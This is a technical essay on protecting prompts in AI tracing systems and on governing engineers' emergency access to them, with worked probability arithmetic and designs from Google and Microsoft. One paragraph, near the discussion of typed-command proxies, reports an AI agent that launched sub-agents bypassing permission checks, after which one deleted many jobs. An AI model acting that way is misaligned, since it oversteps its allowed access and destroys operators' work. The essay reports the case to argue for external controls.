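1. Create a different random string for each route into the system. The insurer would need one each for the user's question, a retrieved document, the arguments and result of a tool call, and a saved memory.
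2. In a test environment with content capture on, confirm that the search finds each string. Without this step, a broken search would look like a clean result.
3. Send new strings through production from a test account. Include a request that fails, since error messages often copy text, and one in which an agent uses another agent as a tool.
4. Wait for exporters, log shippers and nightly backups to run.
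5. Search the trace store, central logs, error monitor, gateway logs, application servers' disks and crash folders, as well as the provider's dashboard and any outside vendors.

The search should also include the string's token IDs, because vLLM can log prompts in that form. Some systems cut long messages short, so it helps to put one string at the start of a long prompt and another at the end.

Sampling can hide a leak. If a trace store keeps one trace in a hundred at random, a single test request has a 99 per cent chance of leaving nothing behind. The chance that the store keeps at least one of *n* requests is:

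1 − 0.99ⁿ

The tester therefore needs 299 requests for a 95 per cent chance of finding the leak. A single request is enough to test an upload hook that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions, because sampling doesn't affect the hook.

The insurer should repeat the test after every upgrade and every incident in which someone changed a setting. The test would have caught Sentry's new default and the gap panilya reported. But it can't find copies in places nobody thinks to search, such as the private repository where Together AI kept sample prompts. Fake secrets like the ones Dragos planted might expose such copies.

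### Allowlists and redaction

Even with content capture off, a trace needs some fields, and the operator has to decide which ones. An allowlist lets only the fields it names leave the application, while a denylist lets through everything except the fields it names.

Vercel's AI SDK uses an allowlist for context, the extra information that developers attach to a call. In one of its examples, the context contains a user ID and a request ID, and the developer permits only the request ID. The library leaves the user ID out of the telemetry without a rule excluding it. If another developer later adds a member's policy number to the context, the library will leave that out too.

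vLLM uses a denylist when it passes environment variables between machines through Ray, a system for running programs on many computers. By default, vLLM copies nearly every variable from the main process to the workers, including access tokens and cloud-storage keys. The operator can list exceptions, but has to think of each secret in advance. vLLM's developers accept this because anyone who can run code in a Ray cluster can already run code on all its machines. An operator that trusts the workers less than the main process needs to write the list.

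An allowlist can still let text through if it permits a free-text field, such as a full error message. When recording of inputs or outputs is disabled, AI SDK replaces the error text in its tracing spans with a generic message, which closes one of the routes described earlier.

Redaction keeps the text but removes the parts that look sensitive. Most redaction tools use regular expressions, which are patterns such as "some characters, an @ sign, then a domain name". By default, Mistral looks for API tokens, email addresses, sequences that resemble card numbers, and IPv4 addresses. Sentry's *Data Privacy* lists email addresses, card numbers, international bank account numbers, US Social Security numbers and bearer tokens (a kind of access credential). Sentry uses fewer patterns on AI conversations than on its other data to keep the conversations readable.

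These patterns miss most of the private information in a medical conversation. Suppose the member types, "I'm Priya Nair, member 40718823. My consultant says I need a pump for my type 1 diabetes. Please reply to priya@example.com." Sentry's filter would remove the email address and leave her name, member number and diagnosis. The insurer could add a pattern for member numbers, but no pattern can cover every way of describing an illness or tell a pasted password from any other word.

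Mistral offers a strict mode that removes the whole value of any field with a sensitive name. This mode is much safer, but it erases most prompts and responses, so the trace is similar to one recorded with content capture off. Mistral calls redaction a safety net and advises customers not to rely on it alone for highly sensitive data.

Mistral's filter runs on the customer's machine, so the original text never leaves the process through the trace. Sentry scrubs text on its own servers, so it receives the original first. If customers send traces through their own OpenTelemetry pipeline, Mistral's redaction setting has no effect, and they have to add a filter to that pipeline.

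An allowlist is the better default for production traces. Redaction is useful as a second check on text the operator has already decided to record, since it can remove an access key that a staff member pasted in by mistake.

### When the evidence was never recorded

The main objection to leaving content capture off is that nobody can go back and record the content after a fault. Sigelman and colleagues made a similar argument for leaving Dapper's tracing on all the time, noting that unusual behaviour is often difficult or impossible to reproduce. Their argument concerned timings, but it applies even more to language models, which can give different answers to the same prompt. Anthropic's engineers had a similar problem with the three bugs they investigated in 2025.

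One answer is for the application to store each request's content separately in an encrypted buffer and delete it after, say, 24 hours, unless someone gets approval to preserve a particular trace. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. The insurer's two model calls involve about 3,340 tokens, or 13 kilobytes of text, so 50,000 such requests a day would fill less than a gigabyte.

The deletion time is harder to choose. A member who gets a wrong answer on Monday may not complain until Thursday, when the buffer no longer holds her conversation. A "report this answer" button would help, because the system could preserve that one conversation with her agreement. The buffer also means the operator is still storing prompts. A thief who obtained the keys could read a day's worth of them, and a customer with a zero-retention contract may not allow the buffer. The operator therefore has to control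 the release of the keys as strictly as access to the prompts.

Storing the text of only a sample of requests exposes fewer people's data. Sigelman and colleagues found that one request in thousands was enough for many common uses of Dapper's traces. Whether that is enough to catch a faulty AI answer depends on how common the fault is. If one in 500 of the insurer's 50,000 daily answers is wrong, members receive 100 wrong answers a day. Keeping the text of one request in a hundred would catch about one of them a day, and one in a thousand would catch about one every ten days. Either rate could help engineers find a recurring fault, but the trace behind a particular complaint would almost certainly be missing.

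Engineers can also try to reproduce the fault with invented inputs. Even without content capture, OpenTelemetry spans can include the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary, and the random seed, if the application set one. Reusing the seed makes a similar result more likely. If the operator also keeps the IDs and versions of retrieved documents, an engineer could discover that the search returned last year's policy, then ask about a pump for an invented member and get the same wrong answer.

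Debugging without captured content works well when the fault depends on a document, a setting or the length of a prompt, but poorly when it depends on a member's exact words or an odd combination of facts in her claims history. The operator can ask her to send the conversation again, but if she declines or no longer has it, the cause may remain unknown. For an insurer handling medical letters, it is reasonable to accept this in order to keep everyone else's conversations out of the trace store. A company whose assistant recommends recipes might choose to capture content.

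## Requesting and approving emergency access

Before an incident begins, an operator that keeps content capture off should settle on a procedure for turning it on. Suppose that at 2 a.m. the insurer's assistant starts sending members garbled answers. The insurer's engineers find no fault in their own software and call the model provider, whose other customers haven't complained. The provider's on-call engineer sees normal response times and no errors. She will probably have to read at least one prompt and its answer to find the cause.

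A complete procedure takes her request through eight states:

| State | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The form gives an open incident's number, a reason, the data wanted and a duration | The system returns the form and grants nothing |
| Identity | She is on call, has her security key and is using a company-managed device | The system refuses, and alerts the security team after repeated attempts |
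| Policy | Her role may ask for this data, and the data belongs to the customer named in the incident | The system refuses or offers a narrower request |
| Approval | A second authorised person agrees that the incident needs this access | A refusal ends the request; silence passes it to the next approver |
| Credential | The system can limit the credential to this person, data and time, and can record its use | The system issues nothing and calls the security team |
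| Use | Each command falls within the approved scope | The system blocks the command and records the attempt |
| Expiry | No session is still open when the time runs out or the incident closes | The system cuts off the session and alerts the security team |
| Review | Someone who was not involved finds that the record matches the reason | The reviewer opens an investigation and can suspend the engineer's right to ask |

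Several of these checks work only if a program can read the reason for access. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, recommends a structured justification, such as a bug, ticket or case number, over free text. For example, when Google's support staff open a customer's payment details, they can attach the case number, and software can confirm that the details belong to the customer who opened the case. The provider's system could check the insurer's incident in the same way. A thief using the engineer's account would then need a real incident about the right customer, or have to create a fake one that the engineer's colleagues could see.

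The identity check has to work even if an attacker has stolen a password or taken over a laptop. Google Cloud (2025) requires staff who want customer data to use a trusted device and a physical security key, among other conditions. For very risky operations, Barrett and colleagues add a confirmation on a separate, hardened phone. Multi-party authorisation stops an insider acting alone, but an intruder who controls many of the company's workstations might control the approver's too. The phone confirmation stops that intruder, but an insider could still confirm her own request.

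A refusal that explains exactly which rule blocked a request can also let an intruder work out the policy by trial and error. Barrett and colleagues would tell callers with few privileges only that the system has denied access. Somewhat more trusted callers would get a code to quote to the security team or use to request temporary access, and trusted callers would learn what they are missing. The on-call engineer should be in the last group, because she has no time during an emergency to guess which approver she needs.

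The credential should last about as long as the task. When it ends, any open sessions must end too, because a shell in a Kubernetes debug container can keep running after the approval has lapsed. Separate limits control what the engineer can read and copy during the session.

An override skips the approval, and it may also skip the identity and policy checks if the sign-in service is down. In that case, the expiry and the review are the main safeguards.

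### Google's NoPe controls

Google calls its controls on human access to production NoPe, short for "No Persons". Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* (2024) describes how they apply to production roles, the identities under which Google's software runs. A member of a role can read, change or delete all the data the role owns and run code with its authority, so permanent membership gives broad standing access. Google judged that it might not be able to remove access completely, because its site reliability engineers must be able to repair the services they look after.

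NoPe makes engineers eligible for a role without making them members. An eligible engineer requests temporary membership and gives a business reason. If another authorised person approves, the engineer joins the role for a limited time, typically less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an ongoing production emergency, so curiosity about an old trace would not be a valid reason.

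Google's safe proxies make most of these grants unnecessary. A proxy can run a harmless command, such as listing how much memory a service uses, without approval. Commands that read or delete data, or shut a service down, need a second person's approval. An approver can judge a single command much better than a request to join a role, because she can see what the command will do.

Engineers at Google once administered machines by logging in over SSH, a standard tool for opening a command line on a remote computer. They continued after it was no longer necessary, partly because people used SSH for debugging and teaching, and partly because other tools might fail in a disaster. Google first recorded and monitored SSH commands centrally. But monitoring only catches misuse after it happens, and a skilled user can disguise commands, so Google then removed shell access for most staff. A few teams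 that work on low-level infrastructure still have it, subject to someone else's approval.

The strictest rules cover what Google calls foundational services, the ones most critical to security. Nobody can get into these alone, even in an emergency, and a security team audits every grant. The one exception is a lockout, when Google's controls keep out the people who need to repair them.

Google Cloud describes grants for its most sensitive roles as "exceedingly rare" but gives no figure. The design also assumes that a qualified approver is always available, which is much easier for Google to ensure than for a company with four engineers.

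### How many prompts to capture

The most important field on the 2 a.m. request is the scope. Suppose the provider handles 200 requests a second, of which the insurer sends 0.5 per cent, and the engineer asks for 15 minutes of capture:

| Scope | Calculation | Prompts captured |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic for 15 minutes | 200 × 15 × 60 | 180,000 |
| The insurer's traffic for 15 minutes | 180,000 × 0.005 | 900 |
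| One request, by its ID | | 1 |

Turning on capture for everyone would record 179,100 prompts from customers who haven't reported a problem, though it is often the easiest option technically because it may be a single setting.

A sensible policy starts from the bottom of the table. The insurer's engineers can supply the ID of a garbled answer, and if the provider keeps recent requests in an encrypted buffer, the on-call engineer can ask for access to that request alone. Without a buffer, the insurer can resend the prompt and the provider can capture only the repeat. One colleague's approval should be enough in either case.

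If a single prompt doesn't explain the fault, she can ask for the insurer's traffic. The policy could require her to say what that prompt didn't show and to get approval from the incident manager and the insurer. Capturing traffic from all customers should require evidence that the fault affects more than one of them, plus approval from someone outside the engineering team.

Fifteen minutes may also be far too long. The calculation for finding a leak in sampled traces applies here. If one answer in 20 is garbled, 59 requests give a 95 per cent chance of capturing at least one garbled answer, and the insurer sends that many in about a minute. A 15-minute capture makes sense for a fault that affects roughly one answer in 300. The policy should therefore limit prompts as well as minutes, and stop the capture at whichever limit comes first.

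The same arithmetic weakens the case for capturing all traffic, even when the fault affects everyone. A random 1 per cent sample of the provider's requests yields 120 prompts in one minute, and only a very rare fault could justify capturing 180,000 prompts.

The engineer may not need access to content at first, because she can move the insurer's requests to other servers without it. If the members then get sensible answers, the fault probably lies in the original servers, and she can wait until her colleagues are awake to decide whether to read prompts.

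### What an obligation adds to a permission

Researchers were looking for a principled way to loosen access rules long before language models needed debugging. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, observed that security systems rarely account for the risks of not granting access. He proposed an "optimistic" system based on the assumption that people have a legitimate reason for what they do, with audit and recovery for when they don't.

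Optimistic access suits actions that can be undone better than those that can't. If the on-call engineer restarts the wrong server, someone can start it again, but if she reads a member's medical letter without good reason, the disclosure can't be reversed. An optimistic system can only deter and punish improper reading of prompts. A hospital may accept that because a patient might die if a doctor can't open a record, but garbled answers about insurance cover are seldom that urgent. An operator could reasonably allow restarts and rollbacks without prior approval but require approval before anyone reads text.

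When Brucker and Petritsch published *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (2009), emergency access usually meant a temporary account with broad powers, such as "root", and more detailed logging. They replaced the account with a series of emergency policies, each a little more permissive than the normal one. An engineer can then override one refusal without gaining every other power on the machine.

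Their model compares policies by what they allow. Policy *p* refines policy *p′*, written *p* ⊑ *p′*, if every sequence of actions allowed under *p* is also allowed under *p′*. The emergency levels are all the policies that the regular policy refines, apart from the regular policy itself:

L = {*p* : *p*_reg ⊑ *p* and *p* ≠ *p*_reg}

The provider's three capture scopes fit this structure. In the table below, each level also permits everything in the rows above it:

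| Level | Permits | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Timings, counts and error codes | Log the query |
| Low emergency | One request, by its ID | Log the request ID; notify the engineer's manager |
| Medium emergency | One customer's traffic, for up to 15 minutes | Notify the customer; delete the copies within 24 hours |
| High emergency | A sample of all traffic | Call the security team; delete the copies within 24 hours |

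The emergency levels are normally inactive, and a separate policy lists the people who may activate them. When the engineer requests access, the system checks the regular policy first and then the active emergency levels, starting with the one closest to normal. It applies the first one that allows the request. If she requests one prompt while the high level is active, she gets it under the low level's terms. If she requests the insurer's traffic while only the low level is active, the system refuses.

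A permission settles only whether the engineer may read the prompt. An obligation is an action the system must take whenever it uses that permission, such as writing a more detailed log or telling an administrator. The component that makes the decision sends the obligations with its answer, and the component that guards the data must carry them out. Without an obligation to notify the insurer, the insurer would learn about the capture only if the engineer remembered to send an email.

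The system can send a notification before it shows the requester any text, and can refuse access if the notification fails. Deletion within 24 hours is harder to enforce because it happens after access is granted, so the operator needs a scheduled job to do it and an alarm in case the job doesn't run.

Brucker and Petritsch also identify an ambiguity in their scheme. Two emergency levels can be equally far from the regular policy and both allow the same request, but carry different obligations. For example, one level might cover traffic from one customer, such as an insurer, and another might cover traffic on one server. If the engineer requests one of the insurer's prompts on that server, her obligations depend on how the programmer ordered the levels. The simplest solution is to give overlapping levels the same obligations.

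### Microsoft's rules for reading prompts

Microsoft has published rules for when its staff may read prompts sent to the models it runs in its Foundry service, including OpenAI's. The rules cover suspected abuse by customers, not debugging. Automated systems look for signs of abuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and outputs. AI models review the sample by default, and people review it where necessary. According to Microsoft, the human reviewers confirm or correct the automated classification.

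Human reviewers can see only text that the system has flagged or that forms part of a potentially abusive pattern. They look up specific requests rather than browsing, using what Microsoft calls "point wise queries using request IDs". They must use secure access workstations, which are locked-down computers reserved for sensitive work, and a team manager must approve each request for just-in-time access. The stored text stays in the customer's region, separated by customer resource. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

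The process is routine, so it counts as just-in-time access rather than break-glass access. Still, it shows that a large provider can have people examine prompts by request ID, which weakens any claim that engineers need to search everything. A debugging team might find the process more restrictive than abuse reviewers do, because the team often doesn't know at first which requests went wrong. The choice of approver is the weakest part. A team manager understands the work but also wants it finished, and may find it awkward to refuse her own staff.

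Microsoft can exempt approved customers from both the storage and the human review. These customers can check in the Azure portal that the `ContentLogging` entry for their resource is set to "false". This confirms the setting, but customers still have to trust that Microsoft's systems apply it.

### Asking the customer

A provider can also ask for approval from the customer whose data is involved. Microsoft does this for its Azure cloud through Customer Lockbox. As Microsoft describes it, a support engineer must first try the standard tools and, if they aren't enough, request more access from an internal just-in-time service. That service checks the scope of the request and how the engineer signed in, and may send the request to a manager. If the engineer needs direct access to customer data, the request then goes to the customer. The customer's approver receives an email, can read the support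 ticket, and approves or denies access for a stated period.

Google's equivalent is Access Approval. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, Google cryptographically signs each request so that the customer can check its integrity, and the customer can revoke an approval at any time. Access also ends if Google closes the associated support case, according to Google Cloud's guide to approving requests.

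Both companies have extended customer approval to AI products. On Azure, Lockbox covers OpenAI models and Azure AI Search, which many companies use as a retrieval store. Topedia's *New admin role in Microsoft Entra* (2026), a post on a system engineer's blog, reports 42 covered services and a separate Lockbox for Microsoft 365 that covers conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Google Cloud's *Supported services* lists Agent Runtime, which hosts customers' AI agents, and Agent Search.

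Silence counts as refusal in all three systems, but the waiting times differ:

| System | What happens if the customer doesn't answer |
|---|---|
| Customer Lockbox for Azure | The request expires after four days |
| Customer Lockbox for Microsoft 365 | The request expires after 12 hours |
| Google Access Approval | Access stays blocked; Google treats the request as dismissed after 14 days without activity |

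A customer that requires its approval for provider access has to be ready to answer requests. Microsoft warns that waiting for approval through Lockbox could prolong an outage in Power Platform, its tool for building business applications. Google Cloud's service-level agreements don't apply to disruption that Access Approval causes, and Google advises customers not to enable the feature on projects that may need high availability and a rapid response from support.

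Azure's version can also leave a customer with no eligible approver, because Microsoft recognises only people who held the right role before it began processing the request. If the insurer follows good practice and has its administrators activate the owner role only when they need it, nobody may hold the role at 2 a.m., and activating it after the email arrives is too late. The insurer can avoid this by permanently giving a few people the narrower role of Lockbox approver, which lets them answer requests without the owner's other powers.

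#### Access the customer never hears about

The most serious limitation of customer approval is that providers reserve the right to skip it in an emergency. Azure sends no Lockbox request when Microsoft has to act urgently to restore a service, prevent the loss or corruption of customer data, or investigate a security or abuse incident. Microsoft calls these "break glass" events and describes them as rare. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, notes that Microsoft can bypass Lockbox for emergency or legal reasons.

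Google can approve its own access request automatically during a time-sensitive outage, and it records the approval. It turns off automatic approval for customers on two data sovereignty plans, EU Data Boundary with Access Justifications and Sovereign Controls by Partners. According to Google's 2025 description of privileged access, its engineers may read data without the customer's approval in an outage but still can't bypass the resource's list of permitted staff.

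Garbled answers for one customer probably wouldn't meet Microsoft's definition of an emergency, because the service is still available and no stored data is at risk. If the insurer used Azure, it could expect an email. But Microsoft alone decides whether an incident is an emergency.

Access that doesn't target customer data can also be exempt from approval. Lockbox doesn't cover a Microsoft engineer who comes across customer data by accident while troubleshooting, for instance in a recording of network traffic. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*, which also apply to Access Approval, include this kind of access, such as a query for the average size of database records.

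These exceptions are poorly suited to AI servers. A provider that dumps the memory of a crashed inference server is trying to fix the server, but the file may contain prompts from dozens of customers in the same batch. It isn't clear that any of those customers would receive an approval request. If they all did, one refusal would block the dump, and the provider could not realistically wait four days for the rest to answer. Customer approval works for a trace store that keeps each customer's data separate, but much less well for shared memory.

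A customer that wants a real veto can keep its encryption keys outside the provider's systems. Google's Key Access Justifications gives the customer a reason each time someone tries to use such a key, and the customer can refuse. This protects stored traces and documents, but not a prompt that an ordinary server has already decrypted to answer it.

### When the approval system is down

An outage can take down the approval service as well as the sign-in service. Barrett and colleagues also consider a faulty update that makes the authorisation system refuse everyone. They recommend keeping an override that normally only the team responsible for running the service can use. If the company's security model doesn't trust users based on their network location, the override should work only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical locks and guards. The company should monitor every use closely,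 and the team should test the override regularly.

Google acknowledges that the panic room contradicts its usual approach, which gives no one extra access for being inside a particular building. The panic room is still a reasonable fallback because a locked door works even when the sign-in service is down.

The traditional solution is an emergency account set up in advance. Brucker and Petritsch describe four steps: creating the account and carefully deciding its permissions and audit trail, distributing the login details so that people can get to them quickly, monitoring every use, and cleaning up afterwards. The login details might be on a printed page in a glass cabinet, a magnetic-stripe card or a smart card. Cleaning up should include changing the password, since at least one person has now seen it.

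Google generates its lockout SSH keys through a separate, auditable process and stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware. An engineer who uses one can act alone, and Google logs a complete transcript of the session.

Bistolfi and colleagues propose emergency accounts whose only permission is to request other permissions. These accounts don't help when the service that receives the requests is down, so an operator needs at least one credential that works without that service. Using it can still require two people, for example if the smart card is locked in one safe and its PIN in another.

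The offline credential is mainly for repairing the authorisation system, so it can be limited to the machines that run sign-in and approvals, with no access to users' prompts. Once those machines are working, the engineer can make an ordinary request for the insurer's trace. This delays her access to the trace, but if an outage has taken down every approval service, she can probably find the cause without reading anyone's medical history.

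### When nobody is awake to approve

More often, the approval service works but the approver is asleep. Calling more people makes an answer more likely. If each approver has an 80 per cent chance of answering within ten minutes, and their failures are independent, three of them give a 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2 per cent chance that at least one will. The real figure is lower because their failures aren't independent: they may all live in the same time zone or rely on the same broken paging service.

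Large companies can have staff in other time zones approve overnight requests, unless rules restrict where approvers can be located. A provider that allows only staff in Europe to see European customers' prompts, as Microsoft does for abuse review, can't use approvers in California and has to pay someone in Europe to work nights.

In the garbled-answers incident, the insurer's engineer is a suitable approver and is awake, since she reported the fault. She can sign in to the provider's support site and approve access to her company's requests. She has a better claim to decide than a sleeping manager at the provider, and she has no reason to approve more than the repair requires. The provider should require the sign-in because a thief could telephone and claim to be from the insurer. She can't approve access to other customers' data, so this works only for the narrower scopes.

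If no approver answers, the operator can let the engineer proceed without approval, but only at the low emergency level. After 15 minutes without a reply, she could read one request by its ID, while the system notifies every approver and the security team. If she had no good reason, she will have seen only one prompt instead of 900. Wider access can wait for a second person, provided she can limit the harm in the meantime by rerouting traffic or switching the assistant off. An insurer would probably rather have its assistant unavailable until 7 a.m. than have it give members nonsense about their cover.

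### Approval by habit

A second approver adds no protection if she approves every request. Barrett and colleagues cite social pressure as one cause, because an engineer may feel unable to refuse a suspicious request from a manager or senior colleague, particularly one standing at her desk. They advise companies, before building a multi-party authorisation system, to make sure that people can say no.

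They suggest two remedies. An approver who felt pressured could refer the request to a security team afterwards, or the company could have someone independent check some or all of the approvals. Even a partial check can catch a persistent offender. If the company audits a random 10 per cent of approvals and an insider gets ten improper requests approved, there is a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that an auditor will review at least one of them. A single improper request would have a 90 per cent chance of escaping the audit, so every approval for the most sensitive scopes needs to be checked.

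Habit can weaken the approval step as much as pressure can. An approver who has seen 50 legitimate requests in a row will tend to approve the next one without checking it. The form can help by describing the request in plain words, such as "read one request from the insurer, for incident 4127, for 30 minutes", instead of naming a permission group. The security team can also send an occasional false request, such as one that cites an incident about a different customer, to see whether approvers reject it. If they approve most of these, one person can effectively get access alone.

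### When emergencies become routine

Hospitals provide the clearest evidence that emergency access is overused. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital's electronic patient records system, which let staff exceed their normal permissions if they gave a reason. Staff did this too often, and too widely across the hospital, for its use to be exceptional. The log was also too large, and the recorded reasons too uninformative, for anyone to audit it for misuse.

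The hospital therefore lost much of the protection that was supposed to make the override acceptable. Legitimate use and snooping by nurses would leave similar entries, and nobody had time to tell them apart. A provider's on-call team is much smaller than a hospital's staff, so its rate of use may differ. But the cause is probably the same, because engineers will also use the override for everyday work if their normal permissions don't fit it.

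Google treats each use of emergency access as a sign of a missing tool. It audits access grants to reduce the number of future ones, for instance by adding a safe command for a job that previously needed broad access. Barrett and colleagues describe a team reviewing the past week's overrides at its regular meeting. Team members know the work well enough to notice when someone keeps opening a resource she doesn't need, or when the same legitimate job keeps coming up.

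A numerical target is harder to get right. Suppose the provider's engineers used the override 30 times in a quarter, 22 of them to read a single trace after a customer complained. Complaints are predictable, so the provider should create a just-in-time route for them, which would leave eight overrides to examine properly. If management ordered the team to stay below ten overrides, the engineers might paste prompts into a chat channel or ask for standing access. A better target is for no reason to appear twice in a quarter without someone starting work on a safer way to do the job. The provider should also report the number of people with standing access next to the number of overrides, so that it can't improve one figure by worsening the other.

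The rarer real emergencies are, the more the operator needs drills to stay in practice. A drill should use an invented customer with invented prompts, and the team should mark it as a drill in the log to keep it out of the usage figures. The team can block its own access to the sign-in service to check that the card in the safe still works, or leave a debugging session open to check that the system closes it on time. It can also have the first approver ignore the call and measure how long the second takes to answer. The insurer should take part at least once, since a Lockbox request emailed to a former employee will expire unread after four days.

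## Limiting what an approved session can read and take away

Approving a session determines who gets in and why, but it doesn't control what that person does next. Suppose a colleague gives the provider's on-call engineer permission to read one of the insurer's garbled answers, and the system opens a shell for her on the inference server. From the shell, she or a thief using her account can read every prompt in memory, copy the server's access keys, and send both anywhere the network allows.

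The operator therefore also has to restrict what she can see during the session, which commands she can run, and where the data can go.

### A ladder of access

Debugging tools differ greatly in how much they expose. An operator can rank them and have engineers start with the least revealing:

| Rung | What the engineer sees | Faults it can often explain |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Totals and averages over many requests | An overloaded server; a bad software release; a jump in errors |
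| Trace without content | One request's timings, token counts, error types, and document IDs and versions | A failed or slow tool; an answer cut short; an agent in a loop; an out-of-date document |
| Masked content | One request's text, with placeholders for names and numbers | Records mixed up between members; a badly formed tool call |
| One request's content | One request's full text | A stale note in agent memory; a fault that depends on exact wording |
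| Live debugger | Selected memory of a running process, perhaps including other customers' prompts | A hung server; corrupted data inside the process |
| Memory dump | Everything the process or GPU held at one moment | A crash that engineers can't reproduce |

The engineer can investigate all three possible causes of the wrong answer about the insulin pump without a debugger. If the search returned last year's policy, the trace shows the document's version, so she doesn't need to read any text. If the claims tool returned another member's record, masked content can reveal the error, provided the masking tool always replaces the same member number with the same placeholder. She would see a question from MEMBER_A followed by claims for MEMBER_B. If the model relied on a stale note, she will probably have to open the request in full.

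Masking happens when the engineer opens the record, so the original stays in storage. Masking misses the same things as redaction at capture, and a rare illness can identify someone even when their name is masked. Masked text still needs access controls, though they can be lighter than those for the original.

The operator should rank tools by how much their output exposes rather than by their names. A GPU dump that omits memory contents exposes little more than a trace, and so does a debugger command that lists only the functions a program is running.

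The engineer should have to justify each move to a higher level of access, just as they would a request for wider capture. Some faults justify skipping levels. For example, a server that hangs may never finish the span that would have recorded the problem.

Before anyone attaches a debugger to a server, the operator can drain it by sending it no new requests and letting the current ones finish. The engineer can then debug it with invented prompts instead of live requests, although cached conversations and fragments of old ones remain in its memory. Draining won't help with a server that has already hung, since its requests never finish.

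### Typed commands in place of a shell

With a shell, an engineer can go straight to the highest level of access. *Zero Touch Prod*, a talk by two Google engineers (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), describes Google's alternative, Zero Touch Production, which requires every change in production to be made by automation, checked beforehand by software, or made through an audited break-glass mechanism. Google enforces much of this with safe proxies, which also control access to user data.

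A case study by Google describes one of them, the Tool Proxy. Google's administrators use many command-line tools, some of which can shut down servers, and adding logging and safeguards to each would have been expensive. The Tool Proxy runs the tools for them instead. To stop a job on Borg, Google's system for running programs across its machines:

1. The engineer types the usual command with a prefix that sends it to the proxy.
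2. The proxy logs the request and checks that she belongs to the administrators' group.
3. Because the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for someone in a separate group of lead administrators to approve it.
4. The proxy runs the command and sends back the output and any error messages.

The servers refuse direct connections except in break-glass situations, so she can't go around the proxy.

Google's sample policy lets an administrator run the Borg tool with any parameters once someone approves, so the approver has to read the command carefully. A command that accepts only certain arguments, each of a fixed type, leaves less to the approver's judgment. The provider could offer one called `show_request`, which takes a request ID, an incident number and a list of fields. The proxy would check that the request belongs to the customer named in the incident and return only the listed fields.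 A text search in a shell, by contrast, would accept any pattern and any folder.

Google Cloud calls such interfaces narrow APIs and prefers them wherever a team can specify its work in advance. For teams that can't, a program on each machine runs arbitrary commands, but only if they come from a proxy operated by Google's security team. To evaluate a command, the proxy can use its arguments, its environment, how often the engineer has run it, and the engineer's reason for running it. Engineers can still run unforeseen commands if a colleague approves them.

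These checks have to run somewhere the caller can't switch them off. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document of that name, describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents with an option that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, and has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the option. A proxy on a separate machine doesn't depend on the caller's settings, so it can restrict both careless agents and malicious engineers.

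Proxies also create new risks. An error in the policy can let the wrong people in, and an intruder who takes over the proxy may be able to see whatever passes through it. Google limits the damage by running each command with the caller's permissions, so the proxy has few permissions of its own.

The proxy can also fail during an incident. If it can't reach the service that stores its logs, Czapiński and Wolafka would let it keep them locally temporarily. If the proxy itself is down, engineers request temporary membership of the production group, which brings back the broad access the proxy was meant to replace. An operator that depends on a proxy should therefore run several copies of it.

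#### Safety checks and rate limits

An approved command can still be a mistake. Google's proxies and automation can query a safety-check service before acting and refuse, for example, to shut down a service that still has users. Google's central safety-check service dates to 2009 (Schulman and Perot, 2018). The provider could use the same kind of check to refuse a debugger on a server that has not been drained of traffic.

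Rate limits restrict how much damage a mistake or a thief can do. Google uses them to spread restarts over time, and Czapiński and Wolafka also list them as a protection against scraping user data. Suppose the provider's proxy shows each engineer at most 20 prompts an hour. A thief with one stolen account would need 5,000 hours, or about seven months, to read 100,000 prompts. Ten stolen accounts would cut that to three weeks, so the proxy should also limit the total across all accounts. AI agents need the same limits because reading doesn't slow them down.

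#### The 13 per cent estimate

Czapiński and Wolafka calculate the risk of giving many people direct access. They assume that each service has 14 engineers and that each engineer has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a major outage by mistake. For one team, the chance of at least one outage is 1 − 0.999¹⁴, or about 1.4 per cent. For 100 services with 1,400 engineers, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 75 per cent. The 0.1 per cent is an assumption, but the calculation shows why a large company can't rely on everyone being careful.

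To estimate how much Zero Touch Production would help, Google set criteria for which outages were in scope, examined what the talk calls a statistically relevant set of postmortems (written reviews of past incidents), and extrapolated to the rest. It estimated that the system could have prevented or mitigated about 13 per cent of the outages in scope, and judged that the savings were significantly larger than the cost of adopting it.

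Google's later case study gives the same 13 per cent figure for "all Google-evaluated outages", which sounds broader than the talk's wording. The talk's slides don't include the number of postmortems, the criteria, or the split between outages prevented and outages shortened. The estimate also depends on engineers' judgments about what would have happened otherwise. It is reasonable evidence that proxies and checks prevent accidents at a company like Google, but it doesn't measure how much data theft they prevent, because stealing prompts rarely causes an outage.

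### Releasing the key to one record

A typed command limits what the on-call engineer can request, but a database administrator could bypass the proxy and read the stored text directly. The operator can prevent this by encrypting each record with its own key, a method called envelope encryption:

1. When the application stores a request's content, it creates a random key and encrypts the content with it.
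2. A separate key service encrypts that key with a master key, which never leaves the service. The operator stores the encrypted key apart from the content.
3. After someone approves access, the approval system signs a short-lived permit that names the engineer, the record and the incident.
4. The proxy sends the permit and the encrypted key to the key service, which checks the permit and returns the decrypted key.
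5. The proxy decrypts the record, shows the engineer the text and discards the key.

Anyone who copies the whole database gets only encrypted text. The proxy never passes the key to the engineer's computer, so she can't use it later on a copy of the record. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, so keys for the insurer's 50,000 daily requests need only about 1.6 MB before the key service encrypts them.

This also makes deletion easier. If the insurer's application had encrypted the trace's content before exporting it, destroying one key would have made all nine trace copies of the consultant's letter unreadable, provided nobody had kept a backup of the key.

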